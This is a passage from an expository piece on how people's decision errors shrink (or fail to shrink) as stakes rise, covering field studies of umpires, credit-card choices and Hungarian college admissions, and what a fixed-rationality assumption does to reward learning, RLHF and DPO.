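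Higher stakes have opposite effects on cautious and bold people in this model. Multiplying the payoffs by s multiplies the difference in value by s^(1−r), so the exponent k with respect to money is 1 − r. With all payoffs ten times larger, someone with an r of 0.5 would choose the gamble 3% of the time instead of 25%. Someone with an r of 2 has a k of −1 and would choose it 48% of the time instead of 33%. The second prediction is absurd, because the more cautious person would be choosing almost at random between $50 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of paying only $10.

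Two people with very different values of r can also choose the gamble equally often. Someone with an r of 0.5 and someone with an r a little above 1 would both have a 25% chance of choosing it, so an observer who sees only this choice cannot tell them apart, even if β is known. Wilcox designed contextual utility to solve this problem, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail when gambles have more than three possible outcomes.

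They recommend adding the noise to r instead. A person's risk aversion then varies from one choice to the next, and the person takes the gamble whenever r is below 0.19, the level at which the two options in this example are equally good. If r varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the person takes the gamble about 15% of the time. If r varies around 2, the person almost never takes it. Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor doesn't change the 0.19 threshold, so k is 0.

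Estimates of risk aversion depend on where the model puts the noise. In data from 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester put average risk aversion at 0.66 with noise in the values and 0.75 with noise in r. Among the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. In the 2018 journal version, they again warn that the standard approach could bias estimates of people's preferences. But varying r can't explain why someone would take a certain $2.00 over a certain $3.85, because no degree of risk aversion leads to that choice. When people make such choices, the model needs another source of error.

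### Separating inattention from taste

Belzil and Jagelka combine variation in r with a second source of error, lack of effort. They use data from 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, each of whom made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The experimenters paid out one randomly drawn decision.

Thirty of the choices came from lists like Holt and Laury's, in which the payoffs stayed the same from row to row while the chance of the higher one rose steadily. The other 25 came from shorter lists in which the payoffs changed and no row had an obvious answer. On the simple lists, almost 90% of students never reversed a choice after the risky option became more attractive. On the harder lists, two-thirds reversed at least one.

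In the model, the probability of choosing the riskier lottery is

P(risky) = E × P(prefers risky) + (1 − E) × 0.5

where E is the probability that the student makes enough effort to choose the lottery they prefer at that moment. The remaining choices are random. E can depend on how hard the list is, how many choices the student has already made, and the percentage difference between the lotteries' average payoffs, which Belzil and Jagelka call the stakes.

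A student who isn't paying attention errs as often on easy choices as on close ones, whereas small changes in risk aversion affect choices only when two lotteries are almost equally attractive. Of the two sources of error, only inattention can lead a student to choose a lottery that is worse at every level of risk aversion.

Belzil and Jagelka estimated the model separately for each student. The median student made enough effort on nearly all the simple choices but on only about 60% of the harder ones. Since random picks are wrong half the time, that implies errors in about 20% of the harder choices. A one-standard-deviation increase in relative stakes raised E by about 7% on average across all tasks, and moving from the harder lists to the simple ones raised it by 30%. On the simple lists, stakes made no difference for the median student, who was already paying attention.

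Ignoring inattention made the median student look about 50% more risk averse on the harder lists, where the median estimate of r was 0.91 without effort in the model and 0.60 with it. On the simple lists, the estimate was 0.68 either way.

Random errors can bias an estimate even though they favour neither option. Suppose a student prefers the riskier lottery in 80% of the choices on a list but pays attention only 60% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. They will choose the riskier lottery 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time and look more cautious than they are. A student who prefers it in 20% of the choices will choose it 32% of the time and look bolder than they are. Errors move both rates towards 50%, and collecting more choices of the same kind will not remove the bias.

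Once the model included effort, it mattered much less whether the remaining noise was in the lotteries' values or in r. The two approaches gave nearly the same estimates, except for very cautious people. The median student's risk aversion hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 in earlier research. Much of what looked like unstable taste may therefore have been inattention.

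Belzil and Jagelka checked their estimates on five further questions in which students chose among six lotteries. The earlier estimates of risk aversion explained these answers about twice as well after the answers were corrected for inattention. Students with a higher estimated E also did somewhat better on a numeracy test and at school, even after allowing for their self-reported skills and personality. This supports the idea that E measures something real, although six parameters are a lot to estimate from 55 answers.

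The evidence that stakes increase effort is weaker. Large percentage differences between lotteries are easier to notice, so students could make fewer errors on those choices without trying harder. The model also assumes that students can see this difference before deciding whether to think, but working out the two average payoffs is a large part of the task. Finally, the model cannot explain the greater caution Holt and Laury found, because multiplying every payoff by the same factor has no effect in the model.

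### Noise from the range of payoffs

Belzil and Jagelka assume that people read the payoffs correctly and are unsure only about their own tastes. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin (2022) tested whether the perception of payoffs is also noisy. They varied the range of payoffs in an experiment and found that choices became noisier when the range widened, as efficient coding predicts.

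A wider range of payoffs doesn't change what any particular gamble pays, so it gives people no obvious reason to like that gamble more or less. This makes the added noise easier to separate from taste than the effect of multiplying every payoff, which can make people both more risk-averse and less prone to error. Because the range affects noise, β can differ between two experiments that contain the same choice. Someone choosing between $20 for certain and an even chance of $45 may follow their own taste less reliably if the other questions involve sums from $1 to $500 than if they involve sums from $15 to $50.

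## Evidence from real decisions in sport, credit and college admissions

Participants in an experiment usually make unfamiliar choices for an hour. Umpires, borrowers and university applicants have more practice, more time or more to lose. But nobody multiplies their payoffs by a common factor, as an experimenter can, so researchers have to find decisions where the stakes vary for other reasons and the better option is still clear.

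### Calling balls and strikes

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate must decide immediately whether any part of the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above the plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. Otherwise it is a "ball", and four balls let the batter walk to first base. *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues, 2025) used camera measurements to check over 3 million of these calls, made by 127 umpires between 2008 and 2018. The umpires were right 84% of the time.

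To measure how much each call mattered, the researchers used real games to work out how often each situation (the number of outs, balls and strikes and the positions of the runners) leads to each other one. They then simulated 5 million games and counted how often the home team won from each point. A call's importance is the difference between the home team's chance of winning if the umpire calls a ball and its chance if the umpire calls a strike. The average is 1.4 percentage points. For the most important 1% of calls, the difference is at least 8 points. An example is a call in the ninth inning with the bases loaded, nobody out, no balls, two strikes and the batting team three runs behind.

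Archsmith and colleagues' 2021 working paper gives the size of each effect, and the published article reaches the same conclusions. Accuracy rose by 0.61% when a call was one standard deviation more important. It fell by 0.32% when earlier calls in the same half-inning had been one standard deviation more important, and by 0.49% when the umpire could expect more important calls later in the half-inning. The working paper's coefficients suggest that these figures are percentage points, and imply a fall of 0.41 rather than 0.32 for earlier calls. Either way the effects are small, with one standard deviation of extra importance raising accuracy from 84% to about 84.6%.

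We can estimate k roughly by comparing a typical call, which shifts the home team's chances by about 1 point, with one that shifts them by 8. If accuracy rises linearly over that range, it goes from 83.8% to 86.5%, so k is about 0.06. If β were fixed, umpires would get only about one call in a million wrong at the higher stakes. This estimate of k is probably too low for the calls that need care, because umpires only get pitches near the edge of the zone wrong. If half of all calls are too obvious to miss, accuracy on the other half rises from about 68% to 73%, and k is about 0.14, close to the figure for students counting coloured balls.

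These results suggest that umpires have a limited budget of attention. The importance of earlier and later calls doesn't change the pitch an umpire is judging, so it wouldn't affect accuracy if attention were unlimited. Yet umpires do worse after important calls, as if they had used up some of their attention, and before important calls, as if they were saving it. The umpires whose accuracy rises most on important calls also tend to lose the most accuracy before and after them. The break of about two minutes between half-innings seems to restore the budget, since important calls in earlier innings have no measurable effect. The published article also mentions ego depletion, a psychological theory in which mental effort wears people out. That could explain the errors after important calls, but not the errors before them.

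If attention is limited, raising the stakes of every decision affects accuracy very differently from raising the stakes of just one. If every pitch in a half-inning became twice as important, the working paper's estimates imply that accuracy on the average call would rise by about 0.5 percentage points because that pitch mattered more, but fall by 0.4 points because earlier pitches did and by 0.6 because later ones did. The net effect would be a fall of about half a point. The estimates come from comparing pitches within the same game, so they may not hold for games that matter more from start to finish. But they suggest that umpires mostly move attention from minor calls to major ones. If so, a k measured from differences between calls would overstate how much accuracy improves when every call matters more.

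Pitchers could account for part of the pattern. A pitcher who badly needs to avoid another ball may aim for the middle of the zone, which makes the call easier. Adjusting for the speed, spin and movement of each pitch hardly changes the working paper's results, but those adjustments don't include how close the pitch came to the edge of the zone. The effect of importance is also weakest in the ninth inning, where it is less than a third as large as in the third inning, although many of the most important calls come at the end of the game.

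Umpires earn the same salary whichever team wins, so this measure mainly captures how much a call matters to other people. Umpires still have their own reasons to be accurate, because the league reviews their calls, good performers can get extra work after the regular season, and an error at a decisive moment attracts more attention from players, fans and the press. Since the value of a good reputation to an umpire is unknown, the study can't show how accuracy would change if an umpire's own payoff doubled.

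### Paying a fee to save on interest

Credit card customers bear the consequences of their own choices. In *Do Consumers Choose the Right Credit Contracts?* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied a large American bank that, in the late 1990s, let new customers choose between a contract with an annual fee and one with no fee but a higher interest rate. The fee averaged about $20 and lowered the rate by about three percentage points, so paying it saved money for customers who carried more than about $670 of debt through the year.

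About 40% of customers had the contract that turned out to be more expensive for them. Most of these errors cost little. Over half of those who paid the fee borrowed too little to justify it, but they could lose no more than the fee. People who should have paid the fee and didn't could lose far more. Among customers who would have gained from paying, 37% didn't pay when the net gain was $25 a year or less, compared with under 7% when it was more than $300.

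A Boltzmann model fitted to the first group predicts a much steeper fall in the error rate. If the typical gain in that group is $12.50, the middle of its range, an error rate of 37% implies a β of 0.043 per dollar. At a gain of $300, that β predicts about 3 errors per million customers, but 30 of the few hundred customers with gains above $300 made the error. The two observed error rates imply a k of about 0.5.

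This k reflects a wider gap between the two costs, rather than both costs growing by the same factor. A customer with $1,100 of debt weighs a $20 fee against about $33 of extra interest, while a customer with $10,700 weighs the same fee against about $320. If the fee had also grown tenfold, accuracy would probably have improved less.

Differences between people could flatten the curve even if every attentive customer has a fixed β. Suppose 14% of customers tick a box at random and the other 86% follow the Boltzmann model with a β of 0.05 per dollar. At a gain of $12.50, the attentive customers err 35% of the time and the whole group errs 37% of the time. At $300, the attentive customers almost never err, but half of those who tick at random do, so the overall error rate is 7%. This mixture matches both observed figures, and k is 1 for everyone who reads the offer. More than a tenth of all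 customers never used their card during the study, so some people probably gave the choice little thought. But the share of customers with the wrong contract hardly changed when Agarwal and colleagues left out the unused accounts.

Unforeseen borrowing has a similar effect. Customers chose before they knew how much they would owe, but the researchers judged them by what they later borrowed. Someone who always paid in full until they lost their job would appear to have made a very expensive error, even if refusing the fee was sensible at the time. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues looked at customers with at least $25,000 in assets at the bank, who had less need to borrow in an emergency. Among those who refused the fee, 10% still carried more than $1,200 of card debt on average, compared with 12% of all customers who refused it. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors.

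Some of the cheap errors may not be errors. A cautious customer might pay $20 for the lower rate as insurance in case their debts grow, and then never need it.

Customers could change contracts at any time, but only about 4% did. Of the customers who stopped paying the fee, 93% had been in the wrong contract before the change and only 4% were afterwards. Among those who started paying it, the share in the wrong contract fell from 61% to 33%. Larger errors made people more likely to switch, so part of the benefit of high stakes came from correcting a choice later rather than making it carefully the first time.

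### Splitting repayments between two cards

People with debts on two credit cards face an even simpler problem. They should make the minimum payment on both, to avoid penalties, and put everything else towards the card with the higher interest rate until they clear it. This minimises interest whatever they think about risk or saving for the future. Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, tested whether people in the United Kingdom follow this rule, using two years of card records for 1.4 million people.

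Few people with debts on two credit cards repaid them in the way that would minimise interest. The cards' interest rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Gathergood and colleagues calculated that, after making the minimum payments, cardholders should have put 97.1% of their remaining repayments towards the card with the higher rate. They put 51.5% towards it, almost exactly what one would expect if they had ignored interest rates.

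People with more at stake did not put a smaller share of their repayments on the wrong card. This held for three measures of the stakes, which were the difference in interest rates between the cards (up to more than 15 percentage points), the amount repaid (up to £800 a month), and the product of the two, which estimates the interest at issue. The misallocated share rose slightly with the amount repaid, because minimum payments take up less of a large repayment and so more of it should go to the expensive card.

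The comparison by repayment size comes closer than anything else in these field studies to multiplying all payoffs by the same factor. If someone repays £800 instead of £80 at the same interest rates, each misallocated pound costs the same, but they have ten times as many pounds to allocate. People allocated larger repayments no better, which suggests that k is about 0.

Gathergood and colleagues found that a simple rule, which they call balance matching, describes what people do much better. People divide their repayments in the same proportions as their debts:

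repayment on a card / total repayments = balance on that card / total balances

Suppose someone owes £2,000 on a card that charges 25% interest and £1,000 on one that charges 15%, and has £300 to repay. Under balance matching, £200 goes to the first card and £100 to the second. If the minimum payment on the second card is £25, the best split is £275 and £25. The rule ignores interest rates, so swapping the two rates wouldn't change the repayments. Multiplying both debts and the repayment by ten wouldn't change the proportions either, so someone who follows the rule sends about the same share of their money to the wrong card however much is at stake.

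The researchers compared how well balance matching fit the data with the fit of random repayments and of the best machine learning predictions. Balance matching captured more than half of the difference between the two. When they assigned each person's repayment in each month to whichever of several rules fit it best, balance matching was the best fit about half the time, and people who followed it one month tended to follow it again. Card statements display the balance more prominently than the interest rate, so people may pay more on the card where they see the larger number. The researchers don't suggest that anyone calculates exact proportions. Repaying a fixed percentage of each debt would also produce this pattern.

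It is more likely that people didn't realise there was anything to think about than that they decided the savings were not worth the effort. Moving balances to the cheaper card as far as credit limits allowed would have saved the average person with two cards £65 a year. Gathergood and colleagues accept that if working out the best split takes effort every month, even a modest amount could explain why people don't bother. But if people need to learn the rule only once, they could save money for the rest of their lives, and only an enormous effort would explain why they don't. Effort is also a less believable explanation for the larger decisions. Moving £400 of a repayment to a card that charges 15 percentage points more interest saves about £60 over a year, which seems worth a minute's thought.

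These stakes were not randomly assigned. People with large debts may manage money less well, which could hide an improvement that each of them would make with more at stake. The researchers reply that some people had a lot to gain and still ignored interest rates, so effort can't explain their behaviour. That is a fair answer for those people, but it doesn't show how someone with small debts would behave if their debts were large.

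### Giving up a free chance of a tuition waiver

University applicants in Hungary rank their choices in a central system. Most programmes appear twice, once with a tuition waiver and once without, and listing both versions costs no more than listing one. The system gives each applicant the highest choice on their list for which they have enough points, so applicants who put the free version first and miss the waiver still have the same chance of a paid place. In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found that 11% of applicants nevertheless gave up a chance of a waiver, either by leaving the free version out or by ranking it below the paid one.

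Most of these omissions did no harm, because the applicant had too few points for a waiver anyway. But between 12.3% and 18.7% of them did, costing the applicant $6,600 on average. The average loss among everyone who gave up a chance was roughly $800 to $1,200.

Applicants left out the waiver more often when they were less likely to get it. In 2012 the government sharply cut the number of waivers in business and economics, law and social sciences. Shorrer and Sóvágó's earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), compares applications in those fields with those in others. Among applicants straight from school, the share of applications that gave up a free chance at a waiver rose from 5.5% in 2011 to 24.7% in 2013 in the affected fields, but barely changed in other fields.

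Part of that rise could reflect a change in who applied. Students who couldn't afford tuition never list a paid version, so they can't make this error, and some of them may have moved to other fields after the cuts. Even if every application that disappeared had been free of errors, the cuts would still have raised the error rate by almost 10 percentage points. The draft also compares programmes on the same applicant's list before the cuts, so differences between people can't explain the result. When a programme's waiver was 10 places harder to get on a scale of 100, the same person was 0.39 percentage points more likely to give up the chance of getting it, compared with an average rate of 2.2%. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024), the published version of this part of the work, concludes that such choices respond to economic incentives.

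Giving up the waiver gains an applicant nothing, so the stakes here are the waiver's value multiplied by the chance of getting it. A waiver worth $4,500 is worth $2,250 on average to someone with an even chance, but only $45 to someone with a 1% chance. Funded places in the affected fields fell by about 75% between 2011 and 2013, while school leavers' applications fell by about 35%. These figures imply a k between 0.4 and about 1, depending on how one adjusts for the drop in applications and for who stopped applying.

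A constant β could therefore describe how applicants responded to the cuts, but it would have to be much smaller than the β for credit card customers. If applicants in 2011 typically had an even chance of a waiver worth $4,500, an error rate of 5.5% implies a β of about 0.0013 per dollar, about a thirtieth of the figure for customers choosing a card contract. With the customers' β, almost no applicant would have passed up an average gain of $2,250. A β measured on one real financial decision can be badly wrong for another.

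Applicants also had to estimate their chances, and those who lost a waiver had presumably thought they had no hope of one. They showed some care, since the options they left out mostly seemed worthless to them, but they trusted their own forecasts too much when a free line on the form would have protected them. Plans to emigrate may also have played a part, because from 2012 students who accepted a waiver had to promise to work in Hungary for several years after graduating. But the comparison within lists uses earlier years, and the cuts did not coincide with a rise in such omissions in medicine, whose graduates are especially likely to leave the country.

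### Who faces the stakes, and with what help

The four cases give very different values of k, partly because the stakes vary in different ways.

| Decision | What varies | Whose stakes | Rough k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umpire's call | Effect on who wins the game | Mostly the teams' | 0.06, or 0.14 for close calls |
| Card contract | Gap in cost between the contracts | The customer's | 0.5 |
| Card repayments | Amount repaid, difference in interest rates | The borrower's | 0 |
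| Tuition waiver | Chance of getting it | The applicant's | 0.4 to 1 |

Selection is a greater problem in the card studies than in the others. The same umpire makes important and unimportant calls within minutes, and the same student applies to programmes with easy and difficult waivers. But large and small credit card debts usually belong to different people. Someone who expects to owe $10,000 may have had cards for years and know how interest works, which would make high stakes appear more helpful than they are. Or they may be in debt because they handle money badly, which would have the opposite effect.

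Experience helps only if people can see their errors. Umpires spend seven to ten years working their way up to the major leagues, and cameras check every call. They have probably learned most of what they can from practice, so their accuracy now depends on how much attention they give each pitch. A credit card customer who never borrows can see that the annual fee was a waste, and many of the customers who switched contracts had made that error. People who split repayments badly between cards get no similar warning, because each card's statement looks normal. When Gathergood and colleagues followed people for ten months after they opened a new card, the share of their repayments that went to the wrong card did not fall.

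Time to decide explains little of the difference. Umpires have only a moment, yet they become slightly more accurate when a call matters, while borrowers can take days over a repayment and still ignore the interest rate. As with the reasoning problems in Nairobi, extra time doesn't help people who don't know what they have overlooked.

Hungarian applicants had months to decide and plenty of information. The admissions website published the points needed for each programme in previous years, and the form showed the free and paid versions next to each other. Many could also have asked a parent or teacher, who could have noticed a missing waiver at a glance. But applicants from better-off families, who presumably had more educated people to ask, gave up the chance of a waiver more often than others with similar grades. Perhaps they needed the money less, in which case the waiver was worth less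 to them than its monetary value suggests.

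## What a learner gets wrong when it assumes fixed rationality

Most values of k measured so far, in the laboratory and in the field, are well below 1. This is a problem for a learner with a fixed β, which can explain frequent errors only by assigning the options nearly equal values. If people keep making errors in important decisions, the learner will underestimate how much those decisions matter.

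### Shrunken gaps

Suppose an assistant learns a household's preferences from its past choices of phone contract and mortgage. Counting everything the household cares about, the better phone contract is worth 1 more than the worse one, and the better mortgage is worth 10 more. Suppose also that the decisions differ only in their stakes, so s is 1 for the phone contract and 10 for the mortgage.

The household picks the better option with log-odds of β(s) × the true gap. Given enough choices, the assistant can measure these log-odds, but it can't observe β(s). It divides by an assumed value instead, written β̂:

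inferred gap = (β(s) / β̂) × true gap

Suppose the assistant assumes β̂ = 1, which is correct for phone contracts, so it infers the phone gap correctly. For the mortgage, β(s) is 10^(k − 1), so the assistant infers a gap of 10^k instead of 10.

Now a company offers the household a deal that guarantees the better phone contract but carries a 20% chance of leaving it with the worse mortgage. The better contract adds 1 and the worse mortgage subtracts 10, so the deal's true value is 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, and the assistant should refuse it. The next table shows the value the assistant assigns to the deal and the highest chance of the worse mortgage it would accept to get the better phone contract.

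| k | Inferred mortgage gap | Value given to the deal | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | +0.7 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | +0.4 | 32% |
| 1 | 10 | −1.0 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 17.8 | −2.6 | 5.6% |

The assistant wrongly takes the deal whenever k is below about 0.7. With a k of 0.15, the value from the ball-counting experiment, it would accept a 71% chance of a worse mortgage, when it should accept no more than 10%. The error also grows with the stakes. At that k, the assistant infers a gap about a seventh of the true size when the stakes are ten times larger, and a fiftieth when they are a hundred times larger.

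If k were above 1, the assistant would be too cautious. With a k of 1.25, it would value a deal with a 7% risk of the worse mortgage at −0.2 and turn it down, even though the deal is worth +0.3 to the household.

All of this assumes that the household's errors are noise. If most households chose the worse mortgage, the assistant would infer that households want it, and more data would make the assistant more certain of that.

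### A ceiling from lapses

Even a person whose β never changes may sometimes answer without looking. If 10% of choices are random, the error rate never falls below 5%, so the log-odds of a correct choice can't exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A learner that ignores lapses and assumes a β of 1 will never infer a gap larger than 2.9, whether the true gap is 10 or 1,000. For a share ℓ of random choices, the ceiling is

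largest inferred gap = ln((2 − ℓ) / ℓ) / β̂

With 1% of lapses it is 5.3, so removing nine-tenths of the carelessness doesn't even double it.

Lapses distort small gaps much less than large ones. If the household has a β of 1 at all stakes but answers at random 10% of the time, the assistant infers a gap of 0.89 for the phone contract and 2.9 for the mortgage. The assistant therefore values the deal at +0.3 and takes it. It would still take the deal if the true mortgage gap were 1,000.

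Designers of reward learning systems have long known about this problem. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing systems on people's comparisons of video clips lasting one to two seconds. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. This early system allowed for a random answer one time in ten, reasoning that people's error rate does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for such systems, includes simulated teachers whose answers flip to the wrong option with a fixed probability. Flips lower the ceiling further than random answers at the same rate, because half of random answers are still right. When 10% of answers are flipped, the ceiling is 2.2.

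Allowing for lapses removes the ceiling on the inferred gap only if the learner assumes the right lapse rate. If it assumes 10% when the true rate is 12%, people err at least 6% of the time. The learner attributes 5% to lapses and the rest to noise, so it infers a gap of 4.5 whenever the true gap is very large. If the true rate is 8%, the error rate on important choices can fall to 4%, below the 5% minimum in the learner's model. No finite gap then fits best, and the estimate grows until something else stops it.

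Lapses can also distort inferences about taste, as they did for the students whom Belzil and Jagelka studied.

### Too few errors to measure

The opposite difficulty arises when people do choose as the standard model predicts. Under the Boltzmann model, correct choices show only which option is better, and the learner has to estimate the gap in value between the options from how often people err. With a β of 1 and a gap of 10, people err about once in 22,000 choices, so a learner that observes 1,000 choices will see no errors 96% of the time. From 1,000 correct choices, it can conclude that the error rate is probably below 0.3%, which means a gap of at least 5.8, but gaps of 10, 20 and 200 fit those choices almost equally well.

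The estimate then depends on how the designers discourage extreme values. Christiano and colleagues penalized large parameters, adjusting the penalty until the reward model's loss on comparisons it had not trained on was 1.1 to 1.5 times its loss on the training data. This is a sensible way to predict new comparisons, but reward gaps of 6 and 60 predict practically the same answers, so good predictions are not evidence that the model has estimated the size of a large gap correctly.

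The same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO tends to overfit when one response always wins, because widening the gap between the two responses' rewards always improves the fit of the Bradley-Terry formula a little.

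One remedy, identity preference optimisation, penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target. In its simplest form, with a target of 1, a response that wins a share p of its comparisons ends up ahead by 2p − 1. This stops the gap from growing without limit, but also caps it at 1. A response that wins 73.1% of the time leads by 0.46, and one that wins 99.995% of the time leads by 1.0. The Boltzmann model implies true gaps of 1 and 10 for these two, so the method shrinks a tenfold difference to roughly a twofold one, even for people who fit the standard model perfectly.

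A learner could avoid relying on rare errors by using choices between intermediate options. If people choose between losing 10 and losing 9, then between losing 9 and losing 8, and so on down to no loss, the learner can estimate ten small gaps from frequent errors and add them up. But this works only if β is the same in all ten comparisons. If people find it harder to tell 10 from 9 than 1 from nothing, as Weber's law suggests, the learner will underestimate the gaps between larger losses, and therefore the total.

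### When only the ranking matters

These errors don't matter if an assistant only has to recommend the better mortgage, because any positive β̂ gives the inferred gap the right sign as long as people choose the better option more often than the worse one.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved two general results of this kind. They assumed unlimited data and asked which mistakes about human behaviour a learner can make and still reach the right conclusions. Inverse reinforcement learning is inferring a reward function from how someone behaves, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

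Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all possible policies correctly. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model meets this standard however wrong its β is, but fails if it is wrong about anything else. The theorem assumes that the true β is the same in every situation the person faces, so it does not cover a β that changes with the stakes. For example, a Boltzmann model with a single β cannot describe a household that has one β for phone contracts and another for mortgages.

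The weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward function have the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann learner meets it if, in every situation, people choose the best action more often than any other and choose every action at least occasionally. A β that varies with the stakes satisfies this condition. Answers to the reflection test in Nairobi did not, because the most common one was wrong.

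This second theorem is consistent with the example, in which the assistant takes a bad deal even though the household usually picks the better option, because the theorem concerns situations in which the learner has watched people choose. If the assistant had seen many households consider the same deal, and most had refused it, it would have learnt to refuse it too. In the example, it goes wrong because it works out the value of a new choice by combining gaps from two old ones, and only one of those gaps has shrunk.

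Combining values in this way is a major reason to learn a reward function instead of copying what people do. Skalse and Abate also show that even a learner with the correct choice model is not guaranteed to find the best policy when actions have different consequences than they did in training. Kaufmann and colleagues think these results have similar implications for RLHF, although most of the results concern learning from demonstrated behaviour.

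A learner can therefore assume a fixed β fairly safely when it ranks options within one kind of decision where the stakes vary little, but not when it weighs minor benefits against major harms or decides how large a risk is acceptable.

### Staying close to the original model

Chatbot training depends on the size of the gaps even when no risk is involved. The reason is the penalty for departing from the original language model. If τ is the weight on that penalty, Raheja and Pochhi explain, the ideal trained model produces each response with probability proportional to

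(its probability under the original model) × exp(reward / τ)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to answer one question politely or curtly, and equally likely to answer another with a correct or a dangerous dose of a medicine. The true gaps are 1 for politeness and 10 for the dose, and τ is 1. A model trained with the true gaps would be curt 26.9% of the time and give the dangerous dose 0.005% of the time. If k is 0, annotators misjudge doses as often as they misjudge politeness, so the reward model gives both pairs a gap of 1 and the trained model gives the dangerous dose 26.9% of the time. If k is 0.5, it gives the dangerous dose 4.1% of the time.

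These figures match the annotators' error rates. Whenever β̂ × τ is 1 and the original model has no preference between two responses, the trained model makes each error as often as the annotators did.

Developers can reduce the penalty. At a τ of 0.1 and a k of 0, the dangerous dose becomes as rare as it should be, but the curt reply becomes just as rare. Training then pushes the model as far from its original behaviour to avoid a curt reply as to avoid a dangerous dose, which defeats much of the purpose of the penalty. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help either. Christiano and colleagues adjusted theirs to a constant standard deviation, which corrects an error in the overall scale but leaves the ratio between the two gaps unchanged.

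Without a penalty, the trained model would always give the response with the highest reward and get both questions right. But Raheja and Pochhi note that such a model loses variety and fails to reflect minority preferences. It would also still choose a polite reply with a small error in the dose over a curt one without it if the reward model gave too little weight to the error.

### Simulated learners with the wrong β

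The household example assumes unlimited data about a single pair of options in each domain. Researchers have also simulated learners that have only a few observations and many possible reward functions to choose from.

Ghosal and colleagues used a grid of 100 squares in four colours. A simulated person valued each colour differently, and the learner had to work out those values from five pieces of feedback. The feedback could be demonstrated routes, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. One learner assumed a β of 1, another estimated β beforehand, and a third knew the true value. They measured each learner's regret, which is the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that it failed to achieve.

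Estimating β worked almost as well as knowing it. Assuming a β of 1 worked much worse when the person's choices were noisier than that value implies, but did little harm when they were more accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β when its value is uncertain.

They explain the asymmetry with three short proofs. If a person never errs, the true reward function is among those that fit best, whatever β̂ the learner assumes. A higher β̂ makes the learner more confident in fewer reward functions. When a person does err, the probability that the learner assigns to that error under the true reward function falls exponentially as β̂ rises. For example, suppose someone picks an option that is worse by 1, and the learner is comparing the true reward function with one that reverses the two options. With a β̂ of 1, this error shifts the odds against the true reward function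 by a factor of 2.7. With a β̂ of 10, the factor is 22,000, so a single error can outweigh prior odds of thousands to one in favor of the true reward function.

If k is below 1, a learner that measures β on small decisions will overestimate it for large ones, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The harm differs from that in the household example because all the reward functions in the grid had the same overall size. When there were more errors than its β predicted, the learner couldn't infer that the person cared less about everything, so it had to change the relative values of the colours.

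Underestimating β everywhere would not have helped the household. With a β̂ of 0.1 and a k of 0, the assistant infers a gap of 10 for both the phone contract and the mortgage, and then values the deal at +8. A low β̂ keeps a learner from reading too much into a few errors, but the learner can't use it to recover the ratio between two gaps when β differs between the two choices. Even in the grid, a learner that underestimated β often got the sizes of the rewards wrong, although its behaviour hardly suffered.

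Estimating β also helped in some cases where the simulated person was biased as well as noisy. When the person both cared too little about the future and paid too much attention to the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with an estimated β, and 0.05 for a learner given a correct model of the biases. Estimating β made no difference when the person was too optimistic about what would happen. A study with seven real users gave similar results. Estimating β improved inferences from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery, but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

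When the learner could also choose which type of feedback to request, β affected both its choice of question and its reading of the answer. A learner with a fixed β expects a nearly certain answer whenever it believes the gap in value between the options is large, so it has little reason to ask such a question again. It is therefore less likely to discover that people get important questions wrong.

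In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when the learner mistakes a systematic bias for noise. They generated 20 small random problems, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Simulated people with various biases acted for up to 30 steps, and the learner calculated from their actions how likely each reward function was. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers with a β of 10, it could end up giving the true reward function less probability than it had at the start, which is worse than if it had ignored the evidence.

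In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one farther away. A learner that assumes the person looks far ahead but sometimes makes random errors infers that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one. As in the mortgage problem, the learner treats a limitation of the person as a fact about their values.

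A learner that modeled the right kind of bias often did better than the Boltzmann learner, even when it got the strength of the bias wrong. This is encouraging for models that let β vary with the stakes, since nobody knows k precisely.

Errors can also be useful to a learner that understands them. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with one of four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to similar behaviour, and the learner found out almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the learner gained half of the information it needed to identify the reward function. In the random problems, all but one of the types of irrationality they tested could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was valuing rewards on a logarithmic scale, so that a reward of 10 felt only about 3.5 times as good as a reward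 of 1. This is the bias in the study most similar to a k below 1, because it makes large differences look smaller in behaviour.

### Do small modelling errors stay small?

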